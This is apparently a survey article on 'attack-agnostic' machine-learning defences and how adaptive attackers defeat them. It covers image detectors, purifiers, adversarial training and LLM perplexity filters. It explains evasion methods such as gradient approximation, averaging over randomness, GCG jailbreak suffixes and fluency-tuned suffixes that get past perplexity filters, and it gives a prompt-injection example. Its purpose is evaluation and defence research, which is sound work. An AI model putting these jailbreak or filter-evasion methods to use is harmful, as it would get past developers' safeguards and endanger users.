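# Attack-agnostic defences and whether they survive adaptive attackers

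## What it means to defend without knowing the attack

An attack-agnostic defence is one that its designers claim can protect a machine-learning model without any knowledge of the attack it will face. Such a defence is appealing because defences built for particular attacks can fail against others. In *EagleEye*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2018) trained a network for recognising handwritten digits on examples of one known attack, and that attack's success rate fell from 15.3% to 5.9%, but two other attacks still succeeded every time. When they trained the network on a closely related attack instead, the original attack's success rate rose to 82.4%. Designers mean different things by "attack-agnostic", so whether anyone has built such a defence depends partly on the definition.

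### The attacks

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Most of the early work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In an illustration by Ji and colleagues, a neural network reads two speed-limit signs correctly. After a change of a few pixels, which a person would barely notice, it reads one sign as "70 mph" and the other as "30 mph".

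Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. For example, a user might ask for dangerous technical information that the developer trained the model to refuse, and claim it is research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in material that the model will read during its task. For example, an AI office assistant might read a message disguised as an access rule that tells it to invite a stranger to the company's chat workspace before continuing with the user's request.

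Poisoning attacks happen while the developer is still gathering training data, whereas attacks on a finished model are called "evasion". *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who collects questions and answers from many contributors, one of whom slips in dangerous questions paired with helpful answers. A model trained on this mixture becomes more willing to answer such questions for anyone. A developer defending against poisoning doesn't know which training examples are bad, if any, while one defending against evasion doesn't know what the next input will be.

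### Three claims under one label

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, use "attack-agnostic" for defences that work against all attacks. They treat resistance to attackers who know the defence as a separate problem. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, give nearly the same definition and contrast it with "attack-oriented" defences, which are designed for a known attack. But they classify two defences in the reverse of the way many readers would expect. They count adversarial training, in which the developer generates attack examples and trains the model on them, as attack-agnostic, and mathematical guarantees of robustness as attack-oriented, because a guarantee assumes a specific attack.

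Calling a defence "attack-agnostic" can conflate three claims: that its designers used no attack examples in building it, that it assumes nothing about the form an attack will take, and that it holds against every attack in a stated set.

*MagNet* (2017) is a defence built without adversarial examples or any knowledge of how attackers make them. It relies on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, which its designers trained only on ordinary images. The system rejects an image that lies far from the ordinary ones and nudges an image that lies slightly off back towards them. The designers argued that defences in general should be "attack-independent", but a defence can be designed this way and still be weak against an attacker. The method also assumes that some function can measure how far an input lies from the normal ones.

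Liu and colleagues also assume "no prior knowledge of attack details" for their method, CTRL, which rewrites some ordinary training text so that a language model assigns it a higher probability. They use the phrase to describe what the defender does not know, without making any claim about results.

Ji and colleagues ask for a good deal more. The first item on their list of requirements is that a defence should be "universally effective against known and a priori unseen attacks", and they try to get there by assuming as little as possible about the attacker. What they do assume they call the minimality principle: an attacker who wants to go unnoticed makes the smallest change that works. For an input x, a classifier f and a wrong answer o′, the attacker looks for the change r that solves

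min ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = o′.

An attacker who stops altering an image as soon as its classification flips leaves it just across the border between two classes, whereas genuine images tend to lie further inside. EagleEye uses this difference to detect attacks. It makes random changes to an incoming image and records how much change it takes to flip the classification. It then does the same for several altered copies that already lie near a border, and flags the original if it flips about as easily as they do. Against four published attacks on three image datasets, EagleEye caught at least 94% of the adversarial inputs, and at least 87% of its alarms were correct.

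An attacker can respond by continuing past the border. Ji and colleagues tested this by allowing four times the usual distortion and letting the attacks run until the altered image lay about as far from the border as a genuine one. They put the attacker's success at under 40%, which holds for the average of the four attacks on each collection. But an attacker can choose the most effective attack. On photographs of house numbers, the best of the four failed on only 27.2% of images, so it reached the distance it needed on nearly three quarters. The attacks also distorted the images visibly, in most cases more than 2.5 times as much as before, and Ji and colleagues expect a person or some other detector to notice.

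So the universal claim holds only conditionally. EagleEye works against attackers who must keep their changes small, in a system where something else catches those who don't. That is reasonable, but it assumes something about the form of the attack. It is hard to see how a detector could avoid this, since it has to look for something.

Certified defences make the remaining claim, that they hold against every attack in a stated set. A certificate is a proof that no attack in the set can change the model's answer on a given input. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that if a model has a certificate of size ε at some input, no change up to that size can alter the output there, however the attacker found it. The designers can therefore ignore the attacker's method, but they still have to define the set by choosing ε and a way of measuring size. Because the guarantee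 covers only changes within that set, Sun and colleagues could plausibly call such work attack-oriented.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model states the limits on an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They regard it as part of the defence because a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable, and no experiment can disprove a claim whose limits are vague. Some limits are necessary because an attacker who could do anything, including altering the model's internal numbers or replacing the picture with a different one, would trivially defeat every defence. For images, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount.

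The threat model's limits also apply to critics. On this view, someone who defeats a defence by stepping outside its threat model has learned something useful about it but has not broken it. Designers who claim protection against unseen attacks without stating any limits cannot dismiss a successful attack as out of scope.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals and can compute how each part of the input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who receive the model's numerical scores from those who see only the final answer. A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*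 (2025) justifies white-box testing on the grounds that it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement.

Computer security usually follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys private. Carlini and colleagues similarly allow a defence to have secrets if they are as easy to replace as a key and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can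 query the model.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs or tunes the attack against it. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind. Carlini and colleagues call static testing necessary but of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and a new defence may disrupt them by accident. The standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks find harmful inputs by following the gradient, or slope, of the model's error, and a defence can flatten or scramble that slope without removing any of those inputs. An attacker who realises this can recover the slope through repeated queries or follow a different quantity.

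Static tests are still used. *TERM* (November 2026), a jailbreak defence, was tested against seven families of attack, with the same attack prompts used for every defence compared on a given model. This ranks the defences fairly against those prompts but doesn't test them against an attacker who writes new ones. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it, is more explicit about this limit. It distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence from attackers who know that one is present, and states that its fixed attacks cover only the unaware kind.

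### Upper and lower limits

What a test can establish follows from the definition of the thing it measures. In 2021 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, defined robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can usually compute this number. It would mean ruling out every permitted change to every image, and the problem is intractable in general even for very small networks. Researchers therefore close in on it from two sides:

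certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer tests a classifier on 100 images. It classifies 80 correctly under a weak attack, but only 35 under a strong attack that respects the same threat model. For 30 images, there is a proof that no permitted change can cause a misclassification. The first result, 80, was only an upper limit on the number of robust images, because a better attack could succeed where the weak one failed. The strong attack permanently refutes the claim that the model is 80% robust, since no later experiment can undo the misclassifications it found. Its result of 35 is also an upper limit, for the same reason. The proofs set a lower limit of 30 because they cover every permitted attack, including those not yet invented. The true number is therefore between 30 and 35, with five images unresolved.

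The upper limit has to count only the images that survive every attack. Suppose the strong attack in the example was two attacks. If 50 images survived each one but only 35 survived both, the figure to report is 35. Averaging the two would give 50, which is too high because a sensible attacker would use whichever attack works on each image. The success rate that Ji and colleagues reported for attackers who evade EagleEye has this weakness.

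The lower limit holds only for the changes the proof covers. If the 30 certificates cover small changes to pixel values, they guarantee nothing against an attacker who rotates the picture. Each certificate also applies to only one image, so a new image needs its own. A low certified figure does not show that a model is weak, because proof methods often greatly underestimate robustness, especially when the developers did not train the model with the proof in mind.

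For language models, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in a test, that rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, and a better attacker may succeed far more often.

Another reason to distrust figures from weak attacks is that they measure a proxy for the worst case, and models may end up optimised for the proxy (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*). A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until the usual attacks fail may have defeated only those attacks. When Uesato and colleagues switched to gradient-free attacks, the accuracy of several recent defences fell to nearly zero.

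Four kinds of evidence bear on whether attack-agnostic defences withstand adaptive attackers. In an outside re-test, people who did not design a defence try to defeat it, which can refute even a carefully tested claim. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Standard attack suites run the same attacks on every model, which makes the upper limits on robustness comparable. Because these attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of several types of defence, including randomised classifiers, Croce and colleagues exclude those types from their ranking. Human contestants bring ingenuity that automated attacks on language models still lacked in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. If no one succeeds, a contest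 shows only that those entrants found no working attack in the time they had. Only mathematical proof can raise the lower limit on robustness.

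## Outside re-tests of image detectors, filters and purifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, overlapping teams of researchers published four re-tests covering 35 defences, nearly all of them for image classifiers. They found attacks that defeated or weakened 33. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Many of the 33 left the classifier unchanged but preceded it with a detector that rejects suspicious images, or with a filter or purifier that cleans every image.

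### Detectors of odd inputs

A detector of odd inputs assumes that adversarial images differ measurably from natural ones, whichever attack produced them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested that assumption on ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network trained on attack examples, so they were not attack-agnostic. Most of the others looked for a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images, or checked whether blurring or random interference changed the classifier's output.

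Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type and training method but has to build a copy. All of them use the same basic search. Given an image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

min ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards the answer the attacker wants, and c sets how much this matters compared with keeping the change small. An attacker who knows about the detector adds another penalty, which stays positive until the detector accepts the image. The images came from two standard collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

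A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. The detector caught adversarial digits because they put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this effect to MNIST's borders, which are almost always perfectly black because the dataset's makers centred each digit in a frame. The last patterns consisted mostly of border pixels, and ordinary attacks happened to brighten these slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the weight on those patterns unchanged. On the photographs, which have no such border, there was no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

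Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, used the classifier's internal representation of an image to estimate how typical the image was of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the natural images they were made from. The detector did better on digits, where evading it raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

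The detector that held up best, also by Feinman and colleagues, ran the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. It caught 95% of adversarial photographs made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack also largely failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, because a badly scaled penalty made the search hard to steer. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewarded fooling many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, the attack needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes were still invisible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

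Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five of the ten detectors made adversarial images no harder to produce, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Keeping the detectors secret did not protect them either. An attacker working from a copy of one of the trained detectors succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than was needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

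### MagNet and its secret autoencoders

MagNet treats poor reconstruction by its autoencoders as a sign that an image is unusual. It can also compare the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction, which should agree if the image is natural. If an image passes, another autoencoder reconstructs it before it goes to the classifier.

*MagNet* reported over 99% accuracy on digits against nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know the defence's parameters. When the attacker knew them, the autoencoder that redraws images failed on every image. The paper argues that some failure of this kind is unavoidable, because any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples and a defender can at best make them hard to find. It therefore proposes training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. This raised accuracy from zero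 to 80%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet on those terms, without the secret numbers. They trained 32 autoencoders, searched for images that got past all of them, and tested these images on a MagNet that used 16 other autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of photographs. The average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on photographs, so MagNet made the attack somewhat harder.

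An image that fools one autoencoder will often fool another trained for the same task, a property called transferability. Choosing at random among similar defences therefore protects much less than the number of choices suggests. The comparison with a cipher therefore fails, since a wrong guess at a good key reveals nothing about the message.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, a purifier trained to redraw adversarial images as natural ones, on every image they tried. The purifier amplified the attack, as its redrawn images were an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, compared with 4.3 for the attacker's versions.

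### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three causes of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slope that attacks follow. The defence may contain a step with no usable slope, it may use randomness, or its computation may be so long that the slopes shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

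A rounding filter shows how a step can lack a slope. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 10. The classifier's score is the first pixel's brightness minus the second's, and it labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The filter first rounds both values to whole numbers, so the image (5.2, 4.4) becomes (5, 4), which scores 1 and is labelled "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.8.

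Changing either pixel by 0.01 still gives (5, 4) after rounding, so the score stays at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. A careless tester would conclude that the image is safe.

The attacker can get around this by keeping the filter when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the slope. Without the filter, the slope is +1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so the attacker should darken the first and brighten the second. A step of 0.4 gives (4.8, 4.8), which rounds to (5, 5), a tie. Another step gives (4.4, 5.2), which rounds to (4, 5). The score is now −1 and the answer is "dog", with each pixel changed by the permitted 0.8. Trial and error would also work on two pixels, but it would be much harder on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 numbers.

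Athalye and his co-authors call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a filter g and a classifier f, it uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

An attacker can approximate a filter's gradient with that of the identity function because the filter has to leave natural images nearly unchanged for the classifier to recognise them. If a step changes images more than that, the attacker finds a smooth function that approximates it and uses that on the backward pass instead. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well often fails, because the attacker is then attacking a different system.

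Randomness calls for another technique. If the filter adds a random amount to each pixel before rounding, a slope computed from one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore runs the defence k times and averages:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where each tᵢ is one random version of the filter. The result points towards changes that work on average, whatever the next draw turns out to be. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. For one defence that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough to bring accuracy down to zero.

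Athalye and his co-authors applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness against white-box attackers, without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

The re-tested defences included a family of filters by Guo and colleagues. Some were real versions of the rounding example, and another rebuilt each picture from small patches of clean ones. The best filter kept accuracy above 60% in the designers' tests, but accuracy fell to zero under the new attacks. Xie and colleagues resized each image at random and padded it with blank pixels. They dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but the re-testers only had to average over a sample of them. This reduced accuracy from 32.8%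 to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Defense-GAN

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a purifier by Samangouei and colleagues. It uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. Having trained G on ordinary digits, the defender takes an incoming image x, searches for the numbers that bring the generated picture closest to it, and classifies that picture instead:

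f(G(z*)), where z* = arg min ‖G(z) − x‖.

If the generator can only draw ordinary digits, the attacker's changes should disappear. In the designers' own white-box test, the strongest version misclassified under 5% of attacked images. That figure was suspiciously low, because the test did not limit how far the attacker could distort the image, and an unlimited attack should always succeed. Athalye and his co-authors concluded that the attack had failed to get through the defence's long inner search.

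They avoided that search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. They found one for every digit they tried, with about one and a half times the distortion needed without the defence. Because the generator can produce these pictures, even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them to the classifier unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong.

The real version projects images imperfectly. Its search for the closest picture usually stops at a different one, which may no longer work as an attack. The re-testers attacked this version with BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%. The remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the projection rather than from the principle that was supposed to provide it, and an attacker who learned to predict those errors might remove it.

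### After designers began testing adaptively

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defence papers included tests against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences to represent different ideas and reported the results for all of them, not just the easiest to break. Ten of the thirteen papers already included adaptive tests, but every defence lost much of its claimed robustness under the new attacks. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

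The re-testers needed no new techniques, and in several cases they only had to run a known attack properly. One defence combined several classifiers trained to disagree about the wrong answers, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. The re-testers then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and after a few repeats accuracy fell to zero.

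Other failures concerned the attack's objective. A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's scores shift more than they would for a natural one. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave images either unusually close to a border between classes or classified with unusual confidence, and that the detector relied on these traits. They instead altered each image until the classifier gave it the same scores as a natural image of another class. When their attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, though it flagged some natural ones by mistake. EagleEye also relies on attacked images being unusually close to a border.

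The hardest case was a defence by Yin and colleagues, who trained a detector for each class on attack examples. Tramèr and colleagues thought Yin's team had done everything right and expected the defence to survive. The flaw was in the team's own attack, which tried to fool every detector except the one for the true class, although an attacker only needs to fool one. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one class at a time and reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% in another. They doubted that a better attack would reduce it much further.

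ME-Net, a purifier by Yang and colleagues, deletes pixels at random and then estimates the missing ones. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step. Averaging cut accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. A classifier trained on such images was slightly robust even without the purifier, so the idea had some value, though far less than the original figure implied.

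The table compares accuracy under attack before and after the re-tests. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the images and the permitted changes differ.

| Defence | Method | Designers' figure | After re-test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, numbers secret | redraws images with a randomly chosen autoencoder | 80% | 0–1% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the closest generated one | over 95% | 55% | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
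| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
| Error-correcting codes | combines classifiers trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | deletes pixels and fills the gaps | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | blends the image with others and averages the answers | about 57% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |

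The accuracy left after an attack needs to be compared with that of the same classifier without the defence. With mixup inference, the classifier scored 44%, but it scored 42.5% without the defence because its designers had already trained it on attack examples.

### Masking on purpose

Some recent defences openly mask gradients to protect services that show users the model's scores but not its internals. An attacker on such a service has to estimate the gradient by sending many queries. A defence called AAA alters the reported scores so that, over short stretches, an attack seems to be doing worse when it is doing better. The first version did this so consistently that an attacker could aim for worse scores. A later version mixed rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got around this by switching direction whenever the attack stopped making progress,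 which reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Fu and colleagues offer a replacement whose scores change too abruptly for that trick to work. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compute scores whose slope points away from the true one. They observe that attackers can defeat defences that only add random noise by averaging it out. So far, only the designers have run adaptive tests on either defence. Neither defence changes the classifier's final answer on any image, so all the same adversarial examples still exist. Both can make attacks slower and more expensive, which may be useful, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does nothing against an attacker who uses only the final answers.

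### Diffusion purification

The most prominent recent purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. The best known, DiffPure, adds enough random noise to an incoming image to mask the attacker's small changes, but not enough to hide the subject. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the cleaned picture. DiffPure is attack-agnostic by design because the procedure does not depend on how the attacker made the changes.

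Diffusion-based purification also presents an attacker with nearly every obstacle described above. The noise is random, and the denoising is a long chain of neural-network evaluations. A white-box attacker has to trace the slope back through the whole chain, which normally means keeping every intermediate result in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking just five denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte model can take up to 25 gigabytes of memory. The DiffPure paper proposed computing the slope by solving an equation backwards, which keeps memory use constant but saves no time. Other testers use approximations, such as BPDA or a chain with fewer, longer steps.

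The measured robustness of diffusion purifiers therefore depends largely on the quality of these gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which diffusion defences lost substantial robustness under stronger attacks, and warns that approximate gradients may make a purifier look more robust than it is. Its method runs the purification forwards without storing all the intermediate results, then recomputes each part when the attack needs it during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients while keeping memory use manageable.

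In a small experiment, *Keep It Real* (2025) used exact gradients to attack a purifier with only nine denoising steps, few enough to compute the gradient through all of them. The attack started with 64 images that the system classified correctly. After 100 rounds, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

That result supports less than it seems to, because the sample was tiny and the experimenters describe the purifier as a weaker one. The purifier's output also varied so much that it could cause mistakes on unattacked images, so some of the 55 failures may be due more to random noise than to the attack. The ten-out-of-ten rule from the 2018 re-test is one way to distinguish these causes. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can also exploit these random errors. Tramèr and colleagues found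 a randomised classifier that misclassified unaltered digits 5–10% of the time, and they noted that someone could defeat it just by submitting the same image again.

*TARO* (2026), which proposes a purifier of its own, identifies a more specific error in the way people attack some of these systems. Certain purifiers clean an image by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to reduce a measure E of how implausible it looks to a diffusion model or another guide. Each step has the form

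xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇E(xₖ),

where η is the step size. To attack through this step, one needs its slope, which is I − η∇²E(xₖ). Here I is the identity, the slope of a step that does nothing, and ∇²E describes how the purifier's own gradient changes from place to place. A common software tool discards the second term unless the user changes a setting. What is left is the identity, so the tester who believes he has run an exact white-box attack has in fact run the crude approximation from the rounding example. It may still find adversarial images, but a failure to find them says little.

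The complaint that the attack computed its gradients wrongly counts against the purifier, because the error weakens the attack and inflates the purifier's score.

Designers still rely on approximations. *NADD* (2026) uses the shortened chain, which it regards as the most precise approximation available, and averages over 20 random draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from its purifier and gives the attacker full knowledge of it, including the random seed. This improves the test because there is no random variation left to average over, but the attack still uses BPDA. The designers report better robustness than existing purifiers, but their figures are upper limits that an outside exact-gradient attack could lower. On present evidence, diffusion purifiers retain some robustness against attacks that are practical to run, but it is unknown how much they would retain against better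 ones.

### Patches

The most favourable recent comparison concerns adversarial patches, conspicuous printed patterns that can, for example, hide the person carrying them from software that locates people in pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences on 94,000 images with patches from 13 attacks. They then designed adaptive attacks against the defences that had no proof of robustness. Several of these, including SAC and LGS, were easy to bypass. PAD was largely unaffected, and Zmask and Jedi also withstood the attacks. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, was weakened less than its closest rival, NutNet.

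Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the large, complex model inside it, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to randomness. Both are signs of gradient masking, and in 2018 better attacks removed most of the robustness that came from it. Their explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more reassuring. Zmask detects abnormally strong responses inside the network, and Jedi detects areas of high visual disorder. A patch seems to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch. If so, a better method of searching for patches would not help the attacker.

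The protection they give is modest, however. Zheng and colleagues score the software by average precision, which rises as it finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. Against ordinary patches, the average score was 30.7 with no defence, 56.7 with Zmask and 58.9 with Jedi. NutNet reached 76.5 in the same test but was more vulnerable to adaptive attack, so ranking the defences by this test alone would favour a less durable one. PAD scored 76.1 but took about 32 seconds per image, and when the researchers photographed printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches.

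### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and his co-authors could not reduce the robustness claimed for adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practised it. The method chooses the classifier's internal numbers θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where y is the correct answer for image x, ℓ is the classifier's error, and δ is any change that stays within a set limit. In practice the developer attacks the classifier as it currently stands, trains it to classify the resulting images correctly, and repeats. With each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph allowed to change by about 3% of its range, the classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack. That is no triumph, since more than half the images fell, but the attacks worked about as often as the designers had said they would. A related method by Na and colleagues also lived up to its claim, which was a much weaker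 one: about 15% accuracy at half that limit.

Adversarial training uses the gradient to find images on which the classifier fails, then changes the classifier so that fewer of them exist. It does not hide the gradient. The developer must decide in advance what the attacker may do, and training only on changes capped at each pixel gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Sun and colleagues class adversarial training as an attack-agnostic defence, but it meets none of the three meanings of the term. It relies on attack examples, assumes a form of attack, and comes with no proof that it holds against every attack in the allowed set.

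Several designers added adversarial training to their own defences to get the benefits of both, but the combination was often worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. The re-test found 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. ME-Net's combination reached 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. A defence that deliberately made the classifier's response jagged fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training depends on a strong attack to generate its training examples. If the added defence masks the gradient, it weakens that attack, and the classifier isn't trained on the images that would improve it most.

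## Adaptive tests of perplexity filters

Perplexity filters apply the idea behind the image detectors to text. They flag a prompt that looks unlike ordinary writing, whatever produced it. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on those before it. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the text as a whole. For a prompt x of t tokens,

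PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. CTRL lowers the perplexity of training text, but here the developer uses perplexity to decide which prompts a chatbot will read. The developer scores each prompt with a reference model, which can be much smaller than the chatbot, and blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two perplexity checks in the company's guardrail software, both using a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

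Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a log-probability of −2 each, and the attacker adds a suffix of ten random tokens at −8 each. The average is −2.6, so the prompt's perplexity is exp(2.6), or about 13, compared with about 7 without the suffix. Plenty of harmless prompts score 13, so no usable threshold would catch this one. But the suffix alone scores exp(8), or about 2,981. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches of the prompt separately and blocks the prompt if any stretch scores too high.

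The position of the windows affects the score. If a filter cuts the prompt into fixed blocks of ten tokens, a random string of ten tokens may lie half in one block and half in the next. Each block then averages −5 and scores only about 148. A ten-token window that slides forward one token at a time will at some point cover exactly the random string.

### The first tests

Interest in these filters followed greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues. GCG adds a suffix to a request that a chatbot would refuse, then repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix to make the chatbot more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish.

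Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Most of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts scored much lower, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common for very short prompts and for those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A perplexity threshold alone would have blocked too many harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since GCG prompts are long. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set.

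Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which scored much like normal text. They reported this and limited their claim to machine-generated suffixes. They ran the suffix attack only in its default form and did not try to evade the filter. Their classifier is also less attack-agnostic than a plain perplexity threshold, because it was trained on examples of the attack.

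A developer can set a threshold without such examples. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set theirs at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. They tested two filters on five small chatbots, one that checks the whole prompt and one that checks fixed ten-token windows, and both blocked nearly every GCG prompt.

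They then attacked the filters adaptively, in much the way that Carlini and Wagner had attacked image detectors. The search minimised

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl,

where L_target falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to comply, L_ppl falls as the prompt becomes more fluent, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.1, nearly every prompt got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. With α any higher, the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped. The ten-token attacks jailbroke the chatbots 52% of the time, compared with 32% for the longer ones, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. An attack has to do both, so the filter still held success to 32% at most.

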